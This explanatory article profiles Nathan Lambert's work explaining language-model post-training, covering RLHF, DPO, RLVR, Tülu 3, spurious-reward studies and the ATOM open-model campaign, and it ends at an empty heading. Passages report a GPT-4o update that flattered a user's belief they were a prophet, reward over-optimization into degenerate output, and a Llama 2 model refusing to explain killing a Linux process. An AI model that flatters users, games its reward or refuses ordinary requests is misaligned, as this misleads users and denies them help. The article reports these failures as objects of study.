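# Nathan Lambert's influence as a public explainer of post-training

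## Who Lambert is and how he explains post-training

Nathan Lambert is a machine-learning researcher and writer who specializes in post-training, all the training that turns a language model from a predictor of text into a useful assistant, reasoner or agent. He writes Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models and the methods behind them, and has written a textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that OpenAI credited when it released ChatGPT. Until 2026 he led post-training at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle. He now directs another non-profit, Trillium Labs.

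In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, Lambert recalls arriving at Berkeley in August 2017 for a doctorate on microelectromechanical systems and deciding almost at once that he should be working on AI. Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel, two leading researchers in robot learning, declined to advise him, but one of Levine's postdocs eventually took him on. He finished in 2022 and that May joined Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. By his own account, he wasted his time there until ChatGPT came out in November. Then a blog post on RLHF went viral, and the company had him form a team around it. He moved to Ai2 in October 2023, after meeting one of its researchers at a conference in Hawaii where he was teaching an RLHF tutorial. He left in 2026; the episode list on Play Podcasts' *Interconnects* page dates the farewell to 2 June.

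Lambert calls Ai2's main releases team efforts and thinks he gets more recognition for them than he deserves. People have told him that nobody would know about Ai2 without his writing, which he considers exaggerated but partly true. Large teams built the models, but most of the explaining is his own work, so his personal influence is easier to identify there.

His current roles overlap with the subjects he writes about. On Interconnects' about page, *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, he discloses that he has been a paid adviser to Arcee AI and Mercor since June 2026. Arcee AI builds open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Mercor supplies AI developers with expert-made data and evaluations. In Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026), he promised to quit if he felt he couldn't speak his mind. By 20 November 2026, when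 he gave a talk at Cornell, he was using the title executive director of Trillium Labs.

### From base model to assistant

Post-training starts from a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in trillions of tokens of text. In the RLHF Book, the free online version of his textbook, Lambert illustrates what post-training adds with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, then what look like scraps of web pages, including a note that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which Ai2 made by post-training the same base model, replies in two sentences with Bush's name and his dates in office.

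The classic route from one to the other is the recipe OpenAI published in March 2022 for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Lecture 1* of his video course, Lambert goes through the recipe's three steps in order.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. People write good answers to prompts, about 10,000 of them in InstructGPT's case, and the model is trained to reproduce those answers token by token. The mathematics is the same as in pretraining, but the data is different. The model can then answer questions, but its SFT data doesn't include worse answers to compare with the good ones.

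The next step supplies that contrast. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better. In Lambert's example, both answers explain why the sky is blue, but one names Rayleigh scattering and the other waves at "the atmosphere and stuff". From roughly 100,000 such choices, a separate network called a reward model learns to give any answer a score, r. The scores connect to the choices through one formula:

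P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(rA − rB), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If the reward model scores two answers equally, it gives each a 50% chance of being the annotator's choice. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored answer about a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Only the gap matters, so a score of 5 can't be interpreted by itself. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 1, the loss is about 0.31 if the annotator picks the higher-scored answer and about 1.31 if they pick the other, in which case the scores shift further.

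Reinforcement learning is the last step and the one that gives RLHF its name. The model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × (drift from the starting model)

The starting model is the one SFT produced. Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which looks at the answers the model now writes and averages the logarithm of how much more likely each has become since the start. An answer that is now ten times as likely contributes ln 10, about 2.3, which lowers the reward by 0.23 points when β is 0.1.

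The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement, based on a limited set of comparisons. It can give high scores to bad text that is unlike anything the annotators read, and reinforcement learning is very good at finding such text. In one of Lambert's examples, the resulting model just repeats the word "Javascript". The penalty keeps the model's answers close to those of the starting model, where the scores are still meaningful.

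Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in May 2023, gets rid of the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. The ideal solution to the objective above multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β) and rescales. Solve that for r, and an answer's reward becomes β times the logarithm of how much more likely the trained model makes it than the starting model did, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that prompt. In the preference formula one reward is subtracted from the other, so the shared term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the model itself and a file of answer pairs:

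loss = −log sigmoid( β log[π(better)/π₀(better)] − β log[π(worse)/π₀(worse)] )

Here π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the starting model. Lambert tells students that DPO is far simpler and cheaper and reaches "~80% or more" of the final performance. He cites no experiment for that number, so it is best read as a practitioner's rule of thumb. He also says that reinforcement learning generally produces better final models, though the evidence is mixed. One difference is that DPO works from a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning keeps scoring the model's current outputs.

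Lambert has a personal stake in this story. According to the RLHF Book, no influential model used DPO until the autumn of 2023, when Zephyr-Beta from Hugging Face and Tülu 2 from Ai2 made it work, largely by finding a lower learning rate. He says the Stanford linguist Chris Manning thanked him for "saving DPO". That anecdote comes from Lambert himself, and both papers have other first authors. He lists both models among his post-training projects, and his farewell to Ai2 describes his part in Tülu 2 as coaching the lab on releasing models and helping the project succeed.

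Lambert helped to spread the term "post-training". In his Cornell talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026), he says it originated at OpenAI and first became prominent with the release of GPT-4 in 2023.

### How he teaches

Lambert made his name with *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, a Hugging Face article on which he was the first of several authors. It appeared on 9 December 2022, nine days after ChatGPT's release. Lambert et al. opened by quoting ChatGPT's attempt to explain RLHF, then filled in what it had missed, one training step at a time. The timing must have helped, because many people had just started asking how ChatGPT worked.

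Soon afterwards, Lambert committed to writing Interconnects every week, and it now has more than 300 posts. Many of them analyse a new model in detail within days of its release. The post with by far the most likes in the *RLHF* section explains how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. It is dated 21 January 2025, a day after the model came out.

Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, began as a website, and he later worked some of his older newsletter posts into it. His changelog on the site runs from the domain purchase in May 2024, through a first complete draft in April 2025, to final edits for print in April 2026. Manning published the 312-page print edition that July. The web version remains free, and Lambert has built a 12-hour lecture course, example code and a library for comparing a model's answers before and after each training stage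 to go with it. Readers maintain a Chinese translation.

Lambert says he wrote his textbook because basic things were missing from the public record. In Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, he names three topics he says he could find no explanation of online, though that is hard to verify. One is rejection sampling, which means generating many answers and fine-tuning on those the reward model scores highest. Another is character training, which shapes a model's personality. The third is outcome reward models, which estimate whether an answer is correct. Even after writing a chapter on character training, Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, still lists it among the questions researchers have barely explored, including how it affects safety and trust.

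He also teaches in person, including tutorials at the field's large conferences. His talk in Quito, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), started with "what is a language model?" and built up from there. His podcast interviews often run close to an hour. In a June 2026 episode of Interconnects, he and the researcher Finbarr Timbers spent 56 minutes reviewing how frontier laboratories post-train their models.

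### Over-optimization, as he tells it

Lambert's explanation of what goes wrong when a model trains too hard against its reward model is a good example of his method. In *Lecture 9*, he starts with an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI shipped on 25 April 2025. The update made the model validate almost anything, including one user's belief that they were a god and a prophet, and OpenAI withdrew it three days later. In its post-mortem, the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which had overpowered the main rewards. Offline benchmarks looked good and ordinary testers liked the new version. Expert testers said it felt off, but no release test measured flattery.

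He defines over-optimization only then, by contrasting it with overfitting, which students already know. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples and does badly on new examples of the same task. When a model over-optimizes, it does get better at earning reward, even on new prompts, but the reward diverges from what users want. He calls this a measurement problem rather than a failure to generalise. The distinction is useful in practice because testing on held-out data will catch overfitting but may miss over-optimization entirely.

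The experiment comes third. In 2023, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton wanted to know how far one can optimize before true quality falls, but asking people throughout training costs too much. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels, and optimized only against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and fell. The fall started later and was more gradual when the small model was bigger. Lambert warns students that the large model is also a proxy, so scores and true quality will diverge somewhat differently in real systems.

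By design, such a paper leaves out the people using the product. It shows curves but doesn't describe what the failure sounds like or how it gets past a release process. Lambert supplies that part, describing the padding, the over-apologising, and the early Llama 2 model that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process on the grounds that killing is wrong. His contribution is to put other people's science in order and connect it to cases that readers remember. He is also willing to go past the evidence. He says that reinforcement learning always improves whichever objective is easiest to move, but he calls this an intuition himself, and OpenAI's post-mortem doesn't test it against the more ordinary possibility that someone gave the clicks too much weight.

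His best-known analogy has aged less well. He compares a base model to the chassis of a Formula 1 car, which teams build once a year before finding most of their speed in months of adjustment. On this view, post-training draws out ability that is already there. His evidence is OLMoE, a small Ai2 model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 when the team redid the post-training and left most of the pretraining alone. In the same chapter, he attacks the claim in LIMA, a 2023 paper, that models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that alignment only teaches them a format. The two positions are closer than his tone suggests, because on both views the ability is already in the base model. He disagrees with LIMA about how much work it takes to draw that ability out, and whether a few thousand examples are enough.

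Lambert now concedes in The RLHF Book that the chassis analogy will probably hold only for lighter post-training. DeepSeek spent about 147,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, about 5% of what pretraining its base model took. Lambert showed his Cornell audience an outside estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training at Anthropic and OpenAI combined will rise from 5% of all computing in early 2024 to 55% by the end of 2026, which would make it hard to describe as adjustment.

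### Who reads him

Most figures for Lambert's reach come from him or his publisher. He reported just over 70,000 subscribers in June 2026, about 900 of them paying, and Interconnects now advertises more than 80,000. That is a large audience for technical prose, but Raschka reports a larger one for his own blog on language models in *200,000 Subscribers*. Lambert says he would rather keep a niche readership of laboratory researchers, investors and policymakers than grow, but no published survey shows who his readers are.

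Manning's *Nathan Lambert* page credits him with 8,000 citations on Google Scholar and articles "viewed millions of times annually". The page still lists his old job at Ai2, so the counts are probably old too. Citations are also a poor measure of teaching, because they go mostly to research papers with many authors.

The evidence of Lambert's influence in universities is thinner than the publisher's list of guest lectures at Stanford, Harvard and MIT suggests. The Harvard lecture is easy to confirm, since Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, addressed the university's AI safety course on 22 October. But his topic was open models, and one guest lecture doesn't show that the course assigned his book. No syllabus that assigns it has surfaced.

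Testimony from practitioners is better evidence, with reservations. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the people who built RLHF for language models, calls Interconnects "the best blog on this topic" and says he recommends it in his talks. But Lambert chose that quotation for his own about page, and he thanks Schulman in the book for direct help. The endorsements on Manning's page include one from Levine, who once declined to supervise Lambert and now calls the book the first complete reference on reinforcement learning. Lambert describes it more modestly and more accurately as "a quick book for reminders and getting started".

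Unsolicited mentions are better evidence of influence, and the developer Simon Willison, who writes a widely read blog on AI tools, provides a modest example. In *4 posts tagged "nathan-lambert"*, he covers Ai2's Olmo 3 and quotes Lambert on the rise of Chinese laboratories. Those two posts are about open models, not reward models or RLHF.

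## The term RLVR and the open training recipes

The term most closely tied to Lambert is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). It dates from November 2024, when Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, published the recipe with which Ai2 had turned Meta's Llama 3.1 base models into assistants. The last stage keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. A correct answer earns a fixed reward, which the team set at 10 after pilot runs, and a wrong one earns nothing. Training maximises

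(10 if correct, otherwise 0) − β × (drift from the starting model)

If an answer reaches the length limit before it ends, it costs 10 points.

A checker like this is harder to fool than a reward model, but it works for fewer tasks. Lambert compares two prompts in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his book. One asks for the sum of the primes below 20, and a short script can compare the model's final number with 77. The other asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, and no script can determine whether the answer is clear and helpful, as a good one has to be.

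### What Tülu 3 did and gained

The recipe has three training stages, each starting from the model the previous one produced. SFT used about 939,000 prompts. DPO used about 354,000 preference pairs, many of which compared the SFT model's answers with other models' answers. RLVR came last and used only about 30,000 prompts. Half were mathematics problems, 7,473 from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and 7,500 from MATH (competition problems), and a checker compared the model's final answer with the answer key. The other half were instructions with a constraint that code can test, such as writing exactly three paragraphs.

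The team trained models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. These are the scores immediately before and after the RLVR stage. IFEval tests whether models follow constraints like the one about paragraphs. The 405B average leaves out safety tests.

| Model | Average | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 64.7 → 65.1 | 84.3 → 87.6 | 42.0 → 43.7 | 81.1 → 82.4 |
| 70B | 76.2 → 76.2 | 93.5 → 93.5 | 62.3 → 63.0 | 82.6 → 83.2 |
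| 405B | 79.0 → 80.0 | 94.2 → 95.5 | 59.9 → 67.3 | 85.0 → 86.0 |

These gains are modest and come on the kinds of task used for training in this stage. The 8B model's average rose 4.5 points after SFT, with 4.1 from DPO and 0.4 from RLVR. The large MATH gain at 405B partly reverses a loss, because DPO had just lowered that score from 63.4. The 8B model's safety average fell from 87.2 to 85.5. The team chose the 8B checkpoint that did best on MATH and IFEval, which probably inflates those two gains slightly.

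In one side experiment, the team added a reward model's score to the check, which made results noisier and, on GSM8K, worse. In another, the team weakened the drift penalty, and average scores usually fell as the model moved further from its starting point. A correct checker therefore doesn't prevent over-optimization, because the model can still get worse at things the checker doesn't measure.

### One update, worked through

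DeepSeek, the company behind R1, used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, and each answer's reward is compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that 3 of 8 answers are correct and each correct one earns a reward of 1. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.625 / 0.484, or about +1.29, and each wrong one gets about −0.77. The update makes the three correct answers more likely and the five wrong ones less likely. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so a rare success counts for more. If all eight were correct, or all wrong, there would be no difference in reward to learn from. A reward of 10 would produce the same advantages as a reward of 1, because dividing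 by the standard deviation removes the scale.

Tülu 3 used an older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward an answer will earn, and the update depends on the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. If the value model predicts 3.75, a correct answer that earns 10 is 6.25 better than expected, and a wrong answer that earns 0 is 3.75 worse. The team got its best results by starting the value model from an ordinary reward model, so human-style preferences still influenced training even though they no longer set the reward. GRPO has no value model, which saves computing resources, but it needs a group of answers for every question (DeepSeek sampled 16).

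Both algorithms also clip their updates. Once a token's probability has changed by more than a set ratio, they stop pushing it further in that direction.

### The idea, the name, the recipe and the proof

Learning from whether an answer is correct is an old idea, which Lambert calls "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning". Before Tülu 3, STaR and TRICE used correct answers to improve language models' reasoning in 2022 and 2023, and VinePPO later combined PPO with a right-or-wrong reward on GSM8K and MATH. The Tülu 3 paper acknowledges this work, and its team claims to have extended the idea from mathematics to several skills, within a recipe for a general assistant.

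The Tülu 3 team named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), after first planning to call it reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards (RLGT). "Verifiable" covers more cases, since many different programs can pass the same unit test without being compared to one true answer. Lambert is the paper's first author, but it lists seven core contributors and describes the project as a team effort. Latent Space's podcast episode with Lambert, *The RLVR Revolution*, introduces RLVR as "first proposed in his Tulu 3 paper", which gives him more credit than his own book does.

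Whether Tülu 3 was the first full public recipe depends on the definition. In the launch post, also titled *Tülu 3*, Lambert called it "the first fully open recipe for frontier model post-training". According to the paper, no model in the top 50 of Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data at the time. But "frontier" is a generous description of the models. On the team's own tests, the 70B model averaged 76.2, ahead of Meta's assistant version of the same base model (74.1) and Claude 3.5 Haiku (75.3), one of Anthropic's smaller models. The 8B model scored 65.1, behind Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B at 66.5.

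Other labs showed that the method works at scale. OpenAI had released o1-preview in September 2024, two months before Tülu 3. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) describes an experimental model, R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no SFT. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when DeepSeek pooled many answers per question.

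Ai2 capped Tülu 3's answers at 2,048 tokens, while DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero 32,768 and later 65,536, and R1-Zero's answers grew longer as it began to recheck its work. The RLVR run for the 405B Tülu model took 46 hours on 256 GPUs, or about 11,800 GPU-hours, roughly a twelfth of what DeepSeek used for R1's reinforcement learning. The finished R1 was also trained with SFT and with reward models for helpfulness and safety, so RLVR supplemented RLHF rather than replacing it.

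Reasoning models would very probably have appeared when they did even without Ai2. OpenAI was ahead, and DeepSeek had introduced GRPO in its earlier work on mathematics. In Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers*, Lambert says that DeepSeek-V3, released a month after Tülu 3, used a remarkably similar mix of SFT and verifiable rewards, without calling it RLVR. The R1 paper calls its checks "rule-based rewards". Ai2 contributed a common name, along with data and code that people outside those companies could use.

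### What RLVR changes in a model

Researchers then studied whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares trained models with their base models over many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models solved a wider range of problems with many. For example, a base model that gets a problem right 5% of the time will probably fail on a single attempt, but its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is above 99%. If training reduces that 5% to zero while making the model almost certain to solve other problems, the model's overall score will rise when it gets one attempt per problem and fall when it gets 100.

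In *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), Lambert and 13 co-authors trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, several times with GRPO, changing only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised that score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, rewarding answers at random by 21.4, and rewarding any response containing a boxed expression by 13.8. Llama and OLMo 2 models barely improved with spurious rewards, and some got worse.

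Shao and colleagues trace much of this to Qwen2.5-Math's habit of reasoning in Python code that it cannot run. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were meaningless. The first version of the paper didn't settle why, but in a February 2026 revision they attribute the effect to clipping. Without clipping, the effects of random rewards should cancel, because they push a token's probability up as often as down. Suppose that clipping limits a rise in probability to 20%. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach it, because its limit would be 1.08. Clipping therefore holds back rare behaviour more than common behaviour, which strengthens the model's existing habits.

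Others suspect memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames the leak of test questions into Qwen's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates layers of the network that appear to switch the model from reasoning to recall. However, it assumes part of its conclusion by treating questions that the model got right only after training as leaked. One result from Shao and colleagues is consistent with memorisation. On AIME 2024, random rewards added 10.2 points and correct ones 15.3. On AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage and the other rewards changed scores by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

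Neither account explains all the results. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports random-reward experiments on training data absent from Qwen's listed sources, and explains clipping's effect through entropy, the spread of the model's choices. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two tasks, even though that model almost never reasons in code. An improvement shown only on Qwen is weak evidence for a training method, and this practical conclusion is firmer than any of the explanations. The version of *Spurious Rewards* accepted at ICML 2026 recommends meaningless rewards as a routine control.

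Findings are similarly split on whether RLVR improves the reasoning itself. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained models on two combinatorial puzzles, each with a single best solution. Scores rose, but often because the models relied more on superficial shortcuts. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), however, reports that on the hardest MATH problems, accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56 and two measures of reasoning quality rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and from 0.23 to 0.42. Both measures fell in some of its other experiments.

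Part of any gain may also come from how a model presents its answers. Qwen, for example, gained 13.8 points from boxes alone, and *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) examines whether gains outside the training subject also come from presentation.

These studies support Lambert's view that post-training mostly draws out what a base model already has, at least in short runs. Shao and colleagues limit their version of the claim to "the compute scales of open-source post-training pipelines". Their main comparison used 300 training steps, whereas DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400, so the results don't show what happens in the largest runs.

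### From Zephyr to Olmo 3

Tülu 3 belongs to a longer series. Lewis Tunstall led Zephyr-Beta in October 2023, and Hamish Ivison led Tülu 2 a month later. Both used UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference examples made by other people. In March 2024 Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether reward models score the better of two answers higher. Saumya Malik led its successor in 2025.

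Ai2 reused the Tülu 3 recipe directly for OLMo 2, which followed within weeks. Asked how the team got from one to the other, Lambert told Interconnects listeners, "We just applied the recipe." Olmo 3, released in November 2025, added long reasoning but kept the order of SFT, DPO and RLVR. Much of its SFT data came from Qwen and DeepSeek models, so it is partly distilled from them.

Its preference data came from a project Scott Geng led on delta learning, the idea that the difference between two answers can be useful even when neither is good enough to copy. Geng and Lambert (2026) present the idea in *Research in the Wild* with a model that scored 76.0% on grade-school mathematics. Training it to imitate weaker models' answers cut its score to 46.4%, while DPO on pairs of weak answers, one better than the other, raised it to 81.5%.

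Lambert calls Olmo 3 a major accomplishment for the people who built it, but also late and rather rigid. He thinks the team fitted reasoning into its existing recipe because Ai2 couldn't coordinate anything more complicated, and that DeepSeek's approach had a higher ceiling. Timbers, who also worked on Olmo 3, thought a delay of about nine months after R1 wasn't bad. Money was also a constraint. The last run, for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, took nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs, or a little under 148,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about as many for reinforcement learning on the much larger R1, although the hardware may not be comparable.

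Outside Ai2, the term RLVR is easier to trace than the recipe. NVIDIA's procedure comes closest to Ai2's. According to Timbers, NVIDIA put Nemotron 3 Super through three rounds of RLVR, then reinforcement learning on software engineering, then RLHF. Marin, an open-development project at the non-profit Open Athena, released a model called Snowball in October 2026. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, lists RLVR as one of Snowball's four techniques, alongside SFT, model merging and a preference method other than DPO. But he names two outside frameworks, SkyRL and Harbor, as starting points for the software, not Ai2's training code. Alam and Rastogi, at the Rochester Institute of Technology, applied the term and the principle to their own puzzles, with their own datasets and rewards.

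In all three cases, the documented link to Ai2 is a shared term and type of training, which is a weaker link than reuse of Ai2's data, code or benchmark. The cases also can't establish that Ai2 caused the choice of training method, since other groups were already training on checked answers before the term existed.

### Specialist models and rising costs

By 2026 the leading published recipes had changed. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, date the change to MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Xiaomi trained about six specialist models, for areas such as mathematics, coding and search, and merged their skills into one general model by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In this method, the general model, or student, writes its own answer to a prompt. The specialist in that subject then gives the probability it would have assigned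 to each token, and training reduces the student's drift from the specialist, measured the same way RLHF measures drift from the starting model. This corrects the student at every token, whereas RLVR gives one score for an entire answer, which may run to thousands of tokens.

DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra each used more than ten specialists. Lambert and Timbers say this is mainly because a single run that mixes mathematics, code and agent tasks eventually improves one at the expense of another, and because separate teams can build specialists in parallel. NVIDIA found that specialists from substantially different training pipelines didn't merge well. Some developers, including Microsoft with MAI-Thinking-1, still use simpler recipes. RLVR has a place in the new recipes because specialists still go through reinforcement learning, but DPO has largely disappeared.

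These recipes are hard for open groups to follow. In his Cornell talk, Lambert says that complete frontier post-training is rapidly becoming less accessible, much as pretraining was at the beginning of 2023. One reason is that tasks take a long time. In data he shows from a day of training at Microsoft AI, the median attempt at a mathematics or science problem took 7 minutes, and the median attempt at a software-engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

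Suitable tasks are also scarce. Tülu 3 could use existing problems with answer keys, but a task for an agent needs a reproducible environment, an instruction, tools and a grader. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) describes how few candidate tasks turn out to be usable. SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, started from just over 90,000 proposed code changes and ended with 2,294 usable tasks. Developers who reviewed 1,699 of those for OpenAI flagged more than two thirds for removal.

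Lambert thinks the cost problem can be solved with a lot of funding and commitment, and he considers open training environments one of the field's most neglected research questions. Snowball suggests that a non-profit can still build a complete recipe in public, though Feuer estimates that it is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

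## What counts as an open model, and the campaign for American ones

Ai2 published Olmo 3's training data and code along with its weights, which is unusual. Most models that people call open are only open-weight, so outsiders can run them but can't see what went into them. A fully open model comes with its training data and code as well. In Interconnects' *The American DeepSeek Project*, Lambert adds training logs and an account of the developers' decisions to that list.

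Both terms describe what a developer releases, whereas the free-software tradition starts from what users may do. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to share copies, and to share changed versions. A limit on commercial use makes a program nonfree. Users also need the source code, which the GNU Project defines as the preferred form for making changes.

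It is hard to say what that form is for a language model. Developers usually change a model by training its existing weights further, which doesn't require the original data. But they need that data to rebuild the model without some of its sources, or to check whether test questions leaked into training.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, adopted a compromise definition of open-source AI in October 2024. Developers must publish the weights, the complete training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". They must describe all the data and say where to get anything public or for sale, but they may withhold data they can't share. The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* uses medical AI as the main example, because hospitals can't publish patient records.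 Copyright can also prevent sharing, since a text may be in the public domain in one country but not in another.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which sponsors the GNU Project, is stricter. FOSS Force quotes its position that no machine-learning application is free unless users have the four freedoms for all the training data. In a passage quoted in the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, the FSF accepts that a developer may have good moral reasons to keep medical records private. It would still call the system nonfree, though using it might be excusable. The two organisations therefore disagree more about what to call such a system than about what a hospital should do.

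### Three models

| Model | Training data | Licence | Fully open? | Meets OSI definition? | Free by FSF standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Published | Apache 2.0, any use | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| DeepSeek R1 | Withheld | Permissive | No | No | No |
| Devstral 2 (Mistral) | Withheld | No rights above a revenue limit | No | No | No |

An earlier OLMo model passed when OSI volunteers tested the definition, although the OSI says these results weren't certifications. The FSF's standard is harder to meet, because publishing a collection of web pages doesn't give readers the right to redistribute every page in it.

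A business can run, modify and sell DeepSeek R1, so for many purposes the model is as useful as open-source software. But users can't inspect the training data or rebuild the model.

Publishing the data wouldn't make Devstral 2 open, because its licence gives no rights at all to a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue (Willison, 2025, *Devstral 2*). Such a company can download the weights but has no permission to run them, so even "open-weight" is a generous description. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has a milder restriction. Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement once their group's revenue passes $20 million over 12 months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Willison gives Moonshot credit for calling K3 "open weight" and not "open source". If a forum post by jomaris is accurate, G7 ministers agreed in May 2026 to call models with proprietary licences "Weights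 Available", which would cover both Devstral 2 and K3.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF) rejects limits on use even when their aim is ethical. The technology news site Slashdot reports that the foundation considers licences nonfree and unethical if they forbid uses such as surveillance.

### The case for ATOM

Lambert began his campaign on 4 July 2025 with the American DeepSeek Project, a plan to build a fully open model at the scale of DeepSeek's within two years. On 4 August he relaunched it as the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models. In *Towards American Truly Open Models*, published on Interconnects, he calls it a community movement and says he isn't raising money or starting an organisation.

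Lambert begins his argument with research, calling open weights and data "the core currency of recent AI research" because outsiders need a model they can take apart before they can improve it. He argues that closed laboratories put most of their resources into their next model, while the open community works on ideas that may take ten years to prove useful. His example is RLVR, which researchers had studied mostly on Alibaba's Qwen models. The dispute over spurious rewards supports his argument, since outsiders couldn't search Qwen's training data for leaked test questions. But that is a reason for developers in any country to publish their data. Closed laboratories also make important discoveries, as OpenAI did with reasoning models.

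The next premise is that the US has lost its lead. Meta's Llama 3 was ahead of every Chinese open model in July 2024. By August 2025, Chinese organisations had made the top ten open models on the LMArena ranking (formerly Chatbot Arena) and the top three on Artificial Analysis's index of benchmark scores. Derivatives of Qwen made up more than 40% of new language models on Hugging Face each month, while Llama's share had fallen from nearly 50% to 15%.

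Lambert compared Meta to a lone runner racing a team of five, but the comparison was soon out of date because OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, the next day. In November the campaign's website, The ATOM Project, added a list of 13 active American developers. A note with the list said that the number of American labs releasing high-quality models was close to China's, at about 20, but that many of the American labs released smaller models under more restrictive licences.

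Lambert offers the least evidence for his claim that relying on Chinese models is dangerous. He mentions mostly worries rather than documented cases: backdoors, insecure code, censored answers and the possibility that China is undercutting American rivals, as it has with subsidised exports. In July he had called malicious behaviour "very unlikely in the near future", while arguing that nobody could ever prove a Chinese model safe, though the same is true of American open-weight models. He also feared that the only viable products would depend on a few closed American companies.

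He concludes that the US should fund laboratories with at least 10,000 leading-edge GPUs each. The original recommendation was for "at least one lab", later changed to "multiple labs" on the website. He wants the chips concentrated because no one could train a leading model if they were spread over many universities. According to Slashdot's summary of the launch coverage, he estimated that access to 10,000 GPUs would cost at least $100 million. At $10,000 per chip, that figure makes more sense as a minimum for renting than as the price of a cluster. In July he had estimated that the whole two-year project would cost $100 million to $500 million, mostly for computing.

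Signatories, who did not have to pledge money, include Hugging Face's chief executive Clement Delangue, PyTorch co-founder Soumith Chintala, the investor Bill Gurley, and Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. Several had a professional interest in the outcome, including Ali Farhadi, then Lambert's chief executive at Ai2, and Oleksii Kuchaiev of Nvidia, which sells AI chips and builds open models. It's FOSS's *Can America Catch Up?* also names Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, but he isn't among the notable signatories on the later version of the website.

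### What the ATOM Report measures

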